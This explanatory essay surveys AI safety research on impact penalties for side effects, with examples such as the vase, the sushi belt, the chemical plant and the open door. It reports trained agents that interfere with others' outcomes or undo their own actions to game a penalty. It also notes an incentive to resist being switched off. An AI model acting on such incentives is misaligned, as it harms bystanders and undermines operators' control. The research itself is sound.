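# Can an AI avoid harmful side effects without knowing human values?

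## What side effects and impact penalties are, and what "value-agnostic" means

In AI safety research, a side effect is a change an AI agent makes to the world that its task did not require. The usual example is a robot that is rewarded only for getting from point A to point B as quickly as possible. If a vase stands on the shortest path, the robot will walk into it and break it. One possible remedy is an impact measure, a rule that assigns a number to how much an agent's action changes the world, or changes what an agent could still do there. The designers multiply this number by a coefficient and subtract the result, called the impact penalty, from the agent's reward, so that the agent does best by doing its job with little disturbance. Some researchers hoped that such a penalty would work without any information about what people want, because they expected that information to be very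 hard to put into a machine. Others doubt that the penalty can do much good unless somebody builds human values into it.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, pair the vase with a second case, in which the agent's task is to make an omelette. Breaking an egg is as irreversible as breaking a vase. But the agent can reach B without breaking the vase by taking a little longer, whereas it can't make an omelette without breaking eggs. Only the broken vase is a side effect, so irreversibility alone can't distinguish the two cases. A flat ban on making the starting state unreachable would therefore protect the vase but also stop the agent from ever making the omelette, however large a reward its designers attach to it.

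Whether something is a side effect in this sense depends on the task and the world, not on what anyone wants. By contrast, Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, define a *negative* side effect as one that lowers the value still available under the true reward, which would reflect everything the designers want and which the agent does not see. If a robot pushes some dust along the floor as it crosses a room, that is a side effect because the task did not require it, but not a negative one, because it leaves nobody worse off. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, treat side effects as a stand-in for harm to other parties, and note that there is no need to avoid a side effect that everyone likes. Designers who use an impact penalty are therefore betting that limiting change will limit harm.

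### The general form of an impact penalty

Most work on impact measures uses reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which behaviour earns the most reward. The *state* is a complete description of the situation at one moment, including where the robot stands and whether the vase is whole. An *action* is what the agent does at one step, and the available actions usually include a "no-op", which has the same effect as switching the agent off for that step. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. The *reward* is a number the agent receives at each step, and the agent looks for the policy that earns the most reward over time, with later reward counting for less. With a discount factor of 0.99, each step of delay reduces a reward's value by one per cent, so a reward a hundred steps away is worth a little more than a third of the same reward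 now. A world with these parts is called a Markov decision process.

The designers write a task reward, which covers the job and may leave out other things people care about. The impact penalty comes on top. At time *t* the agent takes action *a*ₜ in state *s*ₜ, arrives in state *s*ₜ₊₁, and receives

*r*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) − λ · *d*(*s*ₜ₊₁; *s*′ₜ₊₁)

Here *r* is the task reward. The baseline *s*′ is the state the designers compare the actual state to, and the deviation measure *d* measures how far the actual state is from that baseline. The penalty coefficient λ (some papers write β or μ) sets how much task reward the agent will give up to avoid one unit of impact.

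Some invented numbers show how the formula can treat the vase and the eggs differently. Suppose the robot gets a reward of 50 for reaching B and loses 1 for every step, and that the path through the vase is two steps shorter than the way round. Breaking the vase then gains it 2. Assume that a broken vase counts as one unit of deviation, that the penalty applies once, and that discounting is negligible. Any λ above 2 then sends the robot round the vase. Now suppose the omelette brings a reward of 50 and takes three eggs, each worth one unit of deviation. The penalty for the eggs is 3λ, so making the omelette is still worthwhile as long as λ is below about 16. A λ of 10 gives the right behaviour in both cases. *d* doesn't distinguish expendable eggs from a precious vase. The agent breaks the eggs only because the task reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty. If the path through the vase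 were 20 steps shorter, no single λ would give both results.

A designer who uses this form must choose the baseline, the deviation measure and λ. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) organises its review around these three choices ("regularizer" is another word for the penalty), and most proposals in the literature fit the pattern. The baseline might be the starting state, or the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing. The deviation measure might compare features of the current state and the baseline, or what the agent can still reach from each.

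### Why penalise change in general

A designer who worries about a vase can attach a negative reward to breaking it. But as Amodei and colleagues put it, there may be many different kinds of "vase". A robot that moves a box across a room could also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and nobody can list everything like this in advance. Anything the designers leave out has no weight in the reward, so the agent will accept a major disruption to it in exchange for a tiny gain on the task.

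Amodei and colleagues give two reasons to expect that a general penalty could do better than a list. First, side effects are similar across tasks, since knocking over furniture is bad whether the robot paints or cleans, so a solution for one job might transfer to the next. Second, side effects tend to be bad because they disturb a status quo that may already reflect human preferences. Lindner and colleagues base the approach on the same idea. People have already arranged most environments to suit themselves, so "do not change much" roughly approximates "respect what people want here". This is itself an assumption about human values. It is reasonable for an office or a kitchen but poor for a flooded house, where the residents want nearly everything changed.

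The difficulty of the endless list resembles an older problem in AI, the frame problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* gives the example of a red object in a house. A program has one rule that painting an object gives it a new colour and another that moving an object gives it a new position. Somebody paints the object blue and then moves it to the garden. Anyone would conclude that the object is now blue and in the garden, but the two rules prove only its position, because they don't rule out that moving it changed its colour. The programmer has to add that moving leaves colour alone and that painting leaves position alone. With *M* actions and *N* properties, the program needs almost *M* × *N* extra rules, so twenty actions and a thousand properties would require nearly twenty thousand. A default called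 the common sense law of inertia avoids this by assuming that an action leaves a property unchanged unless there is evidence to the contrary. Ordinary logic cannot express a rule with an open-ended set of exceptions, so researchers had to develop new logics for it, and they have more or less solved the problem in this technical form.

The logicians' solutions do not protect the vase, because they describe what stays the same when an agent acts, and a reward designer needs to specify what should stay the same. An agent may predict with complete accuracy that the vase will break and still have no reason to go around it. An impact penalty turns the logicians' default assumption that things stay the same into a default preference for leaving them as they are, which the agent overrides only when the reward for the task outweighs the penalty for the change.

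The philosopher Jerry Fodor's objection to the law of inertia also applies to this version. Call any particle a "fridgeon" whenever Fodor's fridge is switched on. Turning the fridge off then changes a property of every particle in the universe. The claim that most actions leave most things unchanged holds only once someone has chosen the right properties and excluded ones like "fridgeon", and it is not obvious what principle should guide that choice. A measure that adds up changed properties can't be calculated until someone makes the same choice.

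### Yudkowsky's case for low impact

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on how to align AI with human goals, hoped that the general penalty would be simpler than the list, not just shorter. *Value laden* defines a category as value-laden if an agent could not reliably identify it without a lot of complicated information about human goals. Suppose an AI cures cancer with a drug that raises the patient's level of thyroid-stimulating hormone by 5%. That change is probably unimportant, but if the drug instead raises serotonin by 5% and noticeably alters the patient's mood, most people would call it important. An agent could know everything about blood chemistry and still not know which change matters, so describing "important side effects" to a machine takes a lot of information. The category of all side effects includes both changes and many others, and it may be easier to describe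 because it is so broad, which Yudkowsky illustrates by noting that a library of every possible book contains less information than a library with one book.

*Low impact*, an article on Arbital, a website of explanatory essays, argues that a blacklist, or list of effects to avoid, fails when a powerful AI system gains the ability to affect something nobody thought to list. The article expresses the hope that "have fewer side effects", unlike "avoid these bad effects", has a simple core that an AI could learn from a manageable amount of training.

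The same article gives the best reason to doubt this. If an AI is asked to paint all cars pink, the owners will notice that their cars are pink, and nobody wants to prevent that. If the paint consists of tiny machines that go on copying themselves, the copying is also a further consequence of the finished task. The obvious difference is that people object to the copying and not to the noticing, but a measure that has to make this distinction loses the simplicity that made it attractive. Yudkowsky considers a distinction that doesn't refer to values, in which the penalty might fall on consequences that are unusual for the task. Nearly every way of painting a car pink leads people to notice, and very few ways lead to self-copying machines. But an AI that shuts down a nuclear plant should lean towards preventing any release of radioactivity, rather than aim for the amount typical of a shutdown.

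If the line does depend on values, Arbital suggests two fallbacks. The operators might permit a short list of consequences, such as patients noticing that they feel better, and have the AI minimise all others. Or the AI might sort a plan's effects by size and ask the operators about the large ones. Both options require some human judgement, but far less than a full account of human values would.

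### Three claims under one name

Alexander Turner, who devised the impact measure called attainable utility preservation (AUP), listed sixteen properties that a good impact measure should have. For instance, it should work with any task and in any environment, and it should penalise larger and less reversible changes more heavily. It should also be value-agnostic. He gave the share of originally reachable states that the agent can still reach as an example of a value-agnostic measure, and a neural network that scores the "bad change" between two states as an example of one that isn't. Turner gave two reasons for this requirement. First, impact measures are useful in case value learning fails, and a measure that relied on value learning, the attempt to infer what people want from their behaviour, statements or surroundings, would fail with it. Second, a dependable measure of *bad* impact would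 be as hard to build as an aligned AI, because an agent that minimised it would already be aligned.

In July 2020 Turner withdrew the list as a way of grading impact measures and referred readers to a later series of essays, in which impact means a change in an agent's ability to get what it wants. He withdrew the whole list without singling out value-agnosticism, and the term "value-agnostic" stayed in use. It can refer to any of three claims.

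In one sense, an impact measure is value-agnostic if no term in its formula represents anything that people want. Several measures meet this definition, which anyone can check by reading their formulas. For example, in the AUP experiments of Turner and colleagues, the penalty depends on reward functions that assign every state a random number between 0 and 1.

A much stronger claim is that no information about human preferences is used anywhere in the method, including in the designers' own choices and adjustments. The experiments of Krakovna and colleagues do not meet this standard. Their formula contains no preferences, but they set λ using a "performance" score, hidden from the agent, that represents what the designers truly want. For each penalty in each test environment, they tried eight values of λ between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one whose agent scored best. Lindner and colleagues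 describe a similar practice in the wider field, where designers may start with a high λ and lower it until the agent behaves as they want.

The remaining claim is that an impact measure needs *less* information about preferences than full value learning does. This can be true even if the stronger claim is false. A choice among eight settings carries at most three bits of information, far less than a description of human values, although the designers of a small test world have also decided which objects are in it. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) argues that a meaningful definition of impact depends on which changes humans care about, but presents low impact as a goal that may still be easier to give an AI than the full range of human values.

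Turner's two reasons support only a weaker version of the strong claim. A designer who adjusts λ by watching the agent does bring in preferences, but not through value learning, whose failure Turner wanted to insure against. A measure that uses a few facts about what people care about is also far from a complete measure of bad impact, so it may be easier to build than an aligned AI. The formula alone doesn't show how few facts would be enough or how much harm the agent would then avoid.

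## Measuring change in the features of the world

The most direct way to score an agent's impact is to describe the world with a list of variables and penalise the agent for each one it changes. The penalty formula doesn't represent what anybody wants. For a single room, the list might record whether the vase is whole, where each chair stands and whether the window is open. If the penalty is λ per changed variable, a robot that breaks the vase and knocks one chair out of place receives a penalty of 2λ.

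This becomes much harder when the list has to cover the whole world. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2015) points out that everything an agent does or fails to do physically affects all possible futures. Switching on a computer leaves particles in different places than they would otherwise have been, and the differences grow with time. A penalty on these differences would be huge for every action and would give the agent little reason to prefer one to another. People would care if an AI escaped its operators and killed everyone, but not if the US president's atoms were slightly to the left of where they would have been. Armstrong and Levinstein admit that they want "no important impact", and they try to get it by describing the world more coarsely, without first listing what is important.

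### Comparing the world with the AI on and off

Their AI maximises its task reward *u* minus an impact penalty λ*R*. They cap *u* at a level that is fairly easy to reach and leave *R* uncapped, so that success at the task can't offset unlimited impact. They consider setting λ by the usual method, which is to start with a high value and lower it.

*R* measures how much the world with the AI differs from the world without it. The signal that switches the AI on travels along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. X is the event that the signal gets through, and ¬X is the event that the gas blocks it. The AI has low impact if the world given X is much like the world given ¬X. The gas is needed because a probability conditional on an impossible event is undefined. Any chance of blocking the signal above zero is enough, so the AI can still be almost certain to run.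 The designers also seal the AI in a box, mainly to stop people from seeing whether it is on, since their reactions would also differ between the two cases.

The designers then choose the variables. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest the air pressure in Dhaka, the average brightness of the night at the South Pole, the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange, along with millions or billions of others. The values of all these variables in a world *w* form its "world vector", *V*(*w*). Two worlds with the same vector count as the same world, so a stray atom makes no difference. The impact is the largest gap, over all possible vectors, between the vector's probability with the AI on and with it off:

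*R* = max over *w* of | P(*V*(*w*) | X) − P(*V*(*w*) | ¬X) |

The AI works out *R* from its own estimates, so nobody has to measure all these variables. The variables don't need careful definitions either. "The Shanghai closing numbers" can mean whatever signal comes down a particular wire, as long as it is the same wire in both cases. Armstrong and Levinstein hope that, with a large and varied enough set of variables, an AI can't gain great power without disturbing some of them. They concede that an AI already in control of the world could set every variable to any value, so the penalty has to stop it before it gains that control.

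An invented example with two variables shows how the formula works and where it fails. The variables are whether the pressure in Dhaka is above average and whether the Shanghai index rises today. Each has an even chance, independently of the other, so each of the four combinations has a probability of 25%. If an AI manipulates the exchange so that a rise becomes 90% likely, the two combinations with a rise go up to 45%, the other two fall to 5%, and *R* is 0.2. But each further even-chance variable that the AI leaves alone halves *R*. With thirty variables besides the index, *R* is below one in a billion, although the AI controls the exchange as much as before. Adding variables therefore loosens the constraint, when it was supposed to tighten it. Armstrong and Levinstein say that "softer" versions of the formula could also work. One repair is to take the largest gap over any *group* of combinations.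 The group in which the index rises then gives 0.4, however many other variables there are.

### Breakfasts, butterflies and hurricanes

Using probabilities helps with chaos, where tiny causes have large effects. In Armstrong and Levinstein's example, an AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. Partly because he gets apricots instead of biscuits, he votes for Alice instead of Bob, and his vote decides the election. Armstrong and Levinstein don't want to call the breakfast high impact, since many minor events could have swung such a close vote. Under their measure, the penalty is zero if the AI couldn't foresee the effect and so gives Alice the same chance of winning, say 50%, with or without the breakfast.

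Daniel Filan, host of the podcast AXRP, put a similar puzzle to Victoria Krakovna, first author of the paper with the vase and the omelette. If a butterfly flaps its wings and changes all the weather on Earth a year later, that probably shouldn't count as a side effect, but deliberately sending a hurricane into a major city should. Filan asked how the two differ, except that people care more about the hurricane.

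Comparing probabilities distinguishes a butterfly flapping its wings from an AI steering a hurricane into a city, without referring to what anyone cares about. Suppose the chance of a hurricane hitting the city in a given week is 1%. As far as anyone can predict, it is still 1% after the butterfly flaps its wings, but the AI raises it to nearly 100%. A measure that compares one actual future with one imagined future can't separate the two cases, because both acts rearrange the weather everywhere. Lindner and colleagues report that with most values of λ, an agent penalized by such a measure does nothing at all. With a very small λ it acts, but the penalty may not distinguish a serious side effect from ordinary chaos. In 2021 they recommended comparing probabilities instead, but knew of no concrete method that did so.

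The solution depends on how much the agent can foresee. An AI with a good enough model of the voter would know that apricots would get Alice elected, and the breakfast would then have an impact close to 1. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore consider an AI's limited foresight helpful. Lindner and colleagues point out that making an agent worse at prediction is a poor remedy, because the agent needs to predict the consequences of its actions to avoid side effects.

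A foreseeable change is also not always harmful. If a hurricane is heading for the city and an AI diverts it out to sea, the probability of a strike falls from about 99% to 1%, as large a change as if the AI had caused the strike. Krakovna told Filan that an impact measure probably can't be both value-agnostic and useful, and that one place to include human preferences is the representation of the world that the measure uses.

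### Informativeness and detectability

Armstrong and Levinstein also propose measuring how much it helps a forecaster to know that the AI is on. If the AI has little impact, knowing this should matter no more than knowing any other fact. They take a large set of utility functions, each of which scores whole futures by some standard, and look for the largest change in any function's expected score when the forecaster assumes the AI is on instead of assuming it isn't. Somebody has to choose the functions and fix their scales, since multiplying a function by ten also multiplies its change by ten. One of their suggestions is that a superintelligent AI could pick a set likely to include everything humans may care about. This requires much less information about human values than knowing what people want, but it still uses some.

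Another proposal treats low impact as undetectability. Armstrong and Levinstein infer that a nineteenth-century Londoner had very little impact if an investigator with all of today's evidence can't tell whether that person existed. For an AI, the evidence might be the state of the world fifty years after X. An ideal investigator with all of this evidence might always detect the AI, so they ask how large a random sample of it the investigator needs before the odds for or against the AI's presence are expected to exceed ten to one. An AI that has rebuilt the world leaves traces everywhere, so a tiny sample is enough to detect it. Their printed formula uses the sample size as the penalty, which would penalize the least detectable AI most, so it needs reversing. Even then, an AI could do serious harm that is hard to detect, just as a murder in 1850 that left no trace was as bad for the victim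 as one that was widely reported.

Useful work is often detectable too. A coherent message from the box is strong evidence that the AI is on, so a strict penalty would forbid it. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore exempt the message. They compare the world in which the AI sends a given message with a world in which the AI is off and a random process happens to produce the same message. The penalty then covers every route of influence except the message, which they acknowledge can still be very dangerous.

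### Choosing and weighting the variables

Armstrong and Levinstein hope that using so many variables will make the exact choice of them less important. This is plausible for an AI that sets out to cover the Earth with paperclip factories, because it would change variables on almost any list. The designers still have to leave out some variables, such as the AI's own electricity use, which directly reveals whether the AI is on. They can include the whole county's electricity use if the AI's share is too small to distinguish from normal variation.

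The measured impact also depends on how detailed the variables are. Suppose an AI-run factory releases a chemical that raises the yearly cancer risk of each of a city's ten million residents from 0.50% to 0.51%. If the list has one variable for each resident, and the penalty depends on the largest change in any single variable, the impact is only 0.0001. If the list instead has one variable for whether the city sees more than 50,500 cases, the probability of that rises from about 1% to about 99%, because the AI can foresee about a thousand extra cases even though it can't foresee who will fall ill. The numbers would be the same if the factory had this effect on each resident's chance of getting a haircut today. A designer who lists the total for cancer but not for haircuts is using knowledge of what matters to people.

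A designer can't avoid choosing which properties to count by counting all of them. Satosi Watanabe's "theorem of the ugly duckling", which the philosopher Blumson examines in *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*, shows why. It is named for its conclusion that an ugly duckling and a swan are as similar as two swans. For example, a room might be in one of three states: the starting state, one in which the robot has only made the rug crooked, and one in which it has only broken the vase. If any set of these states counts as a property, there are eight properties.

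| Property | Starting state | Rug crooked | Vase broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| True of no state | no | no | no |
| Nothing has changed | yes | no | no |
| Rug crooked | no | yes | no |
| Vase broken | no | no | yes |
| Vase whole | yes | yes | no |
| Rug straight | yes | no | yes |
| Something has changed | no | yes | yes |
| True of every state | yes | yes | yes |

The crooked rug and the broken vase each differ from the starting state in four of the eight properties. With *n* possible states, any two of them differ in exactly half of the 2ⁿ properties, so a house that has burned down is no further from the starting state than a house with a crooked rug. Counting fewer properties doesn't necessarily help. If we count only the properties that are true of exactly one state, the rug and the vase each differ from the starting state in two. Blumson shows that several philosophical theories that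 admit fewer properties have the same problem.

In *Epistemological Relativity*, Watanabe (1986) proves a general theorem that also covers "grue", a word the philosopher Nelson Goodman invented for things that are green if examined before a certain date and otherwise blue. Like Fodor's "fridgeon", grue is a well-defined property that nobody would put on a list of things to protect.

Blumson's solution is to give the properties different weights. With a weight of 10 for "vase whole", 1 for "rug straight" and 0 for the rest, breaking the vase counts ten times as much as disturbing the rug. The theorem shows that a measure of this kind needs unequal weights, but not that they have to come from human values. Goodman took them to be degrees of importance to somebody, while another philosopher, David Lewis, took them to be degrees of naturalness, which doesn't depend on what anyone thinks. Imafuku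 (2025), in *Similarity as Thermodynamic Work*, weights each property by the length of the computer programs that generate it, with shorter programs counting for more. This method requires someone to choose the machine that runs the programs, but not to specify what people care about.

Value-free weights are therefore possible, but they have no evident connection with harm. "Rug straight" is probably about as easy to describe as "vase whole", and both are ordinary, natural properties, so such weights give little reason to protect the vase more than the rug.

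### The chemical plant

To illustrate the problem, Lindner and colleagues describe an AI that runs a chemical plant. Its reward is proportional to the production rate, and its penalty depends on the mass of waste the plant releases, compared with a plant that isn't operating. The plant can use various reactions, some of which produce toxic waste and others harmless waste such as oxygen.

Lindner and colleagues give no figures, but suppose that two reactions each bring a reward of 100 a day. One releases 10 kilograms of poison and the other 1,000 kilograms of oxygen. With a penalty of λ per kilogram, the AI's net reward is 100 − 10λ for the poison and 100 − 1,000λ for the oxygen. The AI chooses the poison if λ is between 0 and 10, and shuts the plant down if λ is higher. No penalty makes it prefer the oxygen. Comparing probabilities doesn't help either, because the AI can foresee both kinds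 of waste with near certainty. The penalty would also discourage an improvement that nobody had asked for. Lindner and colleagues would want the AI to capture carbon dioxide if it found a way to do so at no cost, but the captured gas would count as a change like any other.

Even if each substance has its own variable, the measure would still penalize a kilogram of oxygen as much as a kilogram of poison. The designers could weight the substances by toxicity, or they could record poison in the river to the nearest part per billion and oxygen in the air only to the nearest per cent, so that the plant's oxygen isn't recorded as a change. Either approach gives the right answer, but both require the designers to know which substance hurts people.

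## Choosing what to compare the agent's effects with

Lindner and colleagues compare the chemical plant's waste with that of an idle plant. They could instead have compared the air and the river with how they were on the day the AI took over, or with how they would be if the AI had skipped only its latest decision. Most impact measures use one of these three baselines, and each can give an agent a reason to do something nobody wants.

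### Three baselines

Krakovna and colleagues define the three options in their 2018 paper. The *starting-state baseline* is the state the world was in when the agent began. The *inaction baseline* is the state the world would be in now if the agent had chosen the no-op at every step from the start. The *stepwise inaction baseline*, which Turner and colleagues introduced, is the state the world would be in if the agent had taken all its earlier actions but chosen the no-op at the latest step.

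Suppose a household robot starts work in a kitchen with dirty dishes and a closed window. The robot opens the window, a resident washes the dishes, and then the robot moves a chair. All three baselines have the chair in its old place. The starting-state baseline also has dirty dishes and a closed window, the inaction baseline has clean dishes and a closed window, and the stepwise baseline has clean dishes and an open window. The robot is therefore penalized for the resident's washing-up under the starting-state baseline, and it stops being penalized for the open window only under the stepwise baseline.

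"Doing nothing" can mean different things. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine a world in which nobody ever switched the AI on, whereas later work imagines an agent that is present but idle. Lindner and colleagues note that the two can differ because an agent's presence can affect its surroundings. For example, a robot standing still in a doorway blocks the way. Krakovna said on the AXRP podcast in 2021 that inaction is usually well defined in a toy world with a no-op (an action that does nothing), but not in the real world.

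On its own, the stepwise baseline misses delayed effects. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still whole one step later. By the time it hits the ground, the agent's latest action is something else, and the vase would have broken with or without that action. Designers therefore use *inaction rollouts*, which compare a simulated future from the actual state with one from the baseline state, with the agent idle in both. The vase breaks only in the first, so the agent is penalized for dropping it.

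Turner and colleagues compare the two futures at a single later step, which misses anything that happens afterwards. Krakovna and colleagues compare them at every later step, and give the difference *k* steps ahead a weight of (1 − γ)γᵏ, where γ is the discount factor. The weights add up to one. If a broken vase counts as one unit of deviation and γ is 0.99, the penalty for dropping a vase that lands three steps later is 0.99³, or about 0.97, almost as much as for smashing it on the spot.

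### The sushi and the vase on the belt

Krakovna and colleagues tested the baselines in gridworlds, which are small simulated worlds made of squares. In one, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry diner, who eats it if it reaches the end. The agent gets a reward of 50 for reaching a goal square, and the trip takes the same number of steps whether or not it pushes the sushi off the belt on the way. Pushing it off is an example of interference, where the agent lowers its own penalty by stopping a change that others would have made. In the other, the belt carries a vase that will break if it reaches the end, and the agent gets a reward of 50 for taking it off. The agent should then leave the vase off the belt. Putting it back would be offsetting, which means undoing the results of one's own actions to return to the baseline.

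The agents learned by tabular Q-learning, in which an agent keeps a table of the future reward it expects from each action in each state and corrects the entries with experience. Each agent trained for 10,000 episodes and had a perfect model of what would happen if it did nothing. Krakovna and colleagues averaged the results over 20 random seeds and scaled them so that 1 stands for the desired behaviour and 0 for interference or offsetting. Since they used the best of eight values of λ for each penalty, a score of 0 means none of the eight prevented the fault.

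In the sushi world, an agent with no penalty scored 0.8, because it had no reason to touch the dish and mostly left it alone. Adding a penalty with the starting-state baseline lowered the score to 0 for two of the three deviation measures, relative reachability and attainable utility. Both compare what the agent can still do with what it could do from the baseline. An uneaten dish keeps options open, so the agent took the diner's food. The third measure, unreachability, depends only on how hard it is to get back to the baseline state. It didn't cause interference, because the agent can never restore the starting state in this world, so the penalty was always at its maximum and had no influence on the agent. Krakovna told AXRP that this result was an artefact of the test world. With either inaction baseline, the agent scored close to 1 under all the penalties, since the diner also eats the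 sushi in the imagined world where the agent does nothing.

In the vase world, the vase breaks if the agent does nothing, so the inaction baseline penalizes the agent for keeping it intact. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an episode lasts 20 steps, the vase breaks at step 5 in the baseline, each later step with an intact vase adds one unit of deviation, and λ is 1. An agent that rescues the vase and keeps it safe gets a reward of 50 and a penalty of 15. If it rescues the vase but then puts it back, so that it breaks two steps late, it gets the same reward and a penalty of only 2.

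The trained agents offset their effects under most of the deviation measures, including every measure that penalises gains in options as well as losses, and the versions of unreachability and relative reachability that count a longer route to a state as a loss. They did not offset under the measures that count only permanent losses. Taking the vase off the belt incurs no penalty under these measures, because the agent can always put it back, so there is nothing to offset. With one version of attainable utility, agents avoided offsetting some of the time, probably because learning had not fully converged. Agents did well with every penalty that used the stepwise baseline, because a rescued vase becomes part of the new baseline.

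### The open door and the winding road

After these tests, the stepwise baseline looked like the best of the three. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) still adopts it because it doesn't penalise inaction or penalise the same action more than once. But *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) recommends against it because of an example with a door.

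The agent's task is to go to the store, and it has to open the front door to leave the house. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. Under the stepwise baseline, the agent is penalised when it opens the door, because the inaction rollout predicts the broken vase. After that, the baseline also includes a broken vase, so the agent can leave the door open without further penalty. Closing the door doesn't undo the first penalty, and Krakovna told AXRP that the stepwise baseline would actually penalise the agent for closing it. Under the inaction baseline, the agent has a reason to close the door, because its effects are compared with a house in which the door never opened.

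*Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Krakovna, posting as Vika, 2020) gives a more alarming version. An agent driving a car accelerates along a straight road towards a red light, where a pedestrian is crossing. If the agent then does nothing, the car keeps its speed. The agent already received the penalty for the predicted collision when it accelerated, so it has no incentive to brake.

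Driving also causes a problem unrelated to delay, because on a winding road, doing nothing at any moment would lead to a crash. Krakovna and colleagues pointed out in 2018 that the crash would spill any coffee in the car, so an agent with the stepwise baseline isn't penalized for spilling it. According to Lindner and colleagues, the inaction baseline has the same fault if the AI takes over from a human driver while the car is moving. "Keep following the road" would be a better default, but it is hard to define without referring to the task. Experts could write a safe default policy for each job, though this takes time and isn't always feasible. Inaction rollouts have a related defect, because they assume that the agent never acts again. A robot that plans to jump must therefore evaluate the jump as if it couldn't prepare for the landing.

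Closing the door and putting the vase back on the belt are both forms of offsetting, which the stepwise baseline discourages and the inaction baseline encourages. But putting the vase back defeats the purpose of the task, which was to keep the vase from breaking. Closing the door doesn't, because nobody wanted it open for its own sake. Krakovna and colleagues suggest using the inaction baseline and capturing this distinction in the task reward. If the agent gets a reward of 1 for every step in which the vase is intact, instead of a single reward for moving it, the agent no longer gains by letting the vase break.

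Lindner and colleagues have three objections. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also make the agent ignore side effects of the finished task. Many tasks have no distinct end state to reward. And an agent that keeps collecting reward after finishing gains a reason to resist being switched off. Daniel Filan raised another problem on AXRP. If an AI invents a cure for cancer, the good consequences include everything the survivors go on to do, and no designer can list all of that in a reward function. Krakovna agreed that this was hard and said a solution might need some information about human preferences.

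Lindner and colleagues propose using a causal graph, a diagram of what causes what. The agent would leave alone anything the completed task causes and be free to undo the rest. This works for the door and the vase, but probably not for another of Filan's examples, in which an AI builds a nuclear power plant that pollutes its surroundings. The finished plant causes both the electricity and the pollution, but people want the AI to clean up only the pollution.

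Naiff and Goel suggest that an incentive to undo recent changes may be useful, but that undoing old ones can do severe harm because people have since made decisions that depend on them. If a robot built a footbridge ten years ago and someone has since opened a shop at the far end, removing the bridge would bring the world closer to the inaction baseline but ruin the shopkeeper's business.

### Rewarding the ability to do future tasks

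Besides changing the baseline, Krakovna and colleagues formally define interference in the 2020 paper. Their definition removes the task reward, so the agent receives only the auxiliary reward meant to prevent side effects. Let *W*(π) be the total discounted auxiliary reward from the start under policy π, and let π′ be the baseline policy, such as always choosing the no-op. An agent with no task should gain nothing by departing from the baseline, so an interference incentive exists if some policy π has *W*(π) > *W*(π′).

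"Avoiding Side Effects by Considering Future Tasks" derives its auxiliary reward from one reason to care about side effects, which is that people may later want the agent to do something else in the same environment. For example, breaking a vase matters because a future task might be to put flowers in it. In the simplest version, each possible future task is to reach a particular state, and the agent receives γⁿ if it would need *n* steps to reach that state from its current one. The auxiliary reward is the average of these values over all possible goal states, weighted equally.

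This version penalises the agent for breaking the vase, but it causes interference. Krakovna and colleagues show this in a world with two states, which could stand for a whole sandwich and an eaten one. By default somebody eats the sandwich, and nobody can make it whole again. Their algebra implies that the agent gains by preventing this whenever the weight on reaching "whole" is more than (1 − γ) times the weight on reaching "eaten". If γ is 0.99, this multiplier is one hundredth, so with equal weights the agent always takes the sandwich away.

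To prevent this, they add an imaginary reference agent, which followed the baseline policy during the current task and then attempts the same future task. The real agent earns its reward only once both have reached the goal. If the real agent needs *n* steps and the reference agent needs *n*′, the auxiliary reward in a world without chance events is

*r*ₐᵤₓ = λ · *D* · Σᵢ *F*(*i*) · γ^max(*n*ᵢ, *n*′ᵢ)

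Here *F*(*i*) is the weight of future task *i*, and *D* is 1 if the current task has ended and 1 − γ otherwise. The agent now gets no reward from tasks that need a sandwich for saving the sandwich, because the reference agent let somebody eat it and can never complete them. If the agent breaks a vase, it still loses the reward for the flower task, which the reference agent could have completed. This provably removes the interference incentive, because the larger of *n* and *n*′ is never less than *n*′, so on every task and at every step the agent receives at most what it would have received by following the baseline. In worlds without chance events, the method gives the same incentives as relative reachability with the inaction baseline.

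Agents that computed this reward exactly took the sushi in every episode when the reward didn't use the reference agent, and never when it did. They caused no side effects in the worlds where an exact calculation was feasible. Agents that estimated the reward with a small neural network took the sushi 0.64 times per episode without the reference agent and 0.05 times with it. They avoided side effects less reliably, causing about one per episode in the hardest world, compared with three for an agent with no auxiliary reward. To set λ, Krakovna and colleagues chose, from eight values, the highest at which the agent could still do its task, instead of using a hidden performance score as they had before.

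Filan pointed out on AXRP that the definition specifies only what an agent without a task should do. An agent that has to cross the room departs from the default whichever route it takes, and the definition gives no reason to prefer a route that leaves the sushi undisturbed. Krakovna agreed.

Chance events cause a deeper problem. Krakovna and colleagues imagine a person who walks into a room and has a 10% chance of knocking over a vase. The agent should not interfere when the person would knock it over, and should not break it otherwise. Comparing probabilities, which helped with butterflies and hurricanes, doesn't guarantee this. If the agent always stopped the person, and broke the vase itself on one in nine of the remaining occasions, the probability of a broken vase would still be exactly 10%. Krakovna and colleagues would therefore compare the agent's effects with what would have happened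 on that particular occasion. A simulator can do this by replaying the same random numbers, but they don't know how anyone could do it in the real world.

### Whether any baseline is neutral

All this assumes a given baseline policy, and Krakovna and colleagues leave the choice of one to future work. That choice appears to involve a judgement about the status quo. Suppose a delivery robot passes a child who is drowning in a pond. Under the inaction baseline, the robot receives no penalty for moving on, because the child would have drowned anyway. If it rescues the child, a measure that penalises all changes may penalise it as much as for drowning a child who was safe. A measure that penalises only lost options is milder, but the example of the vase on the belt shows that it can still give a small penalty for a rescue.

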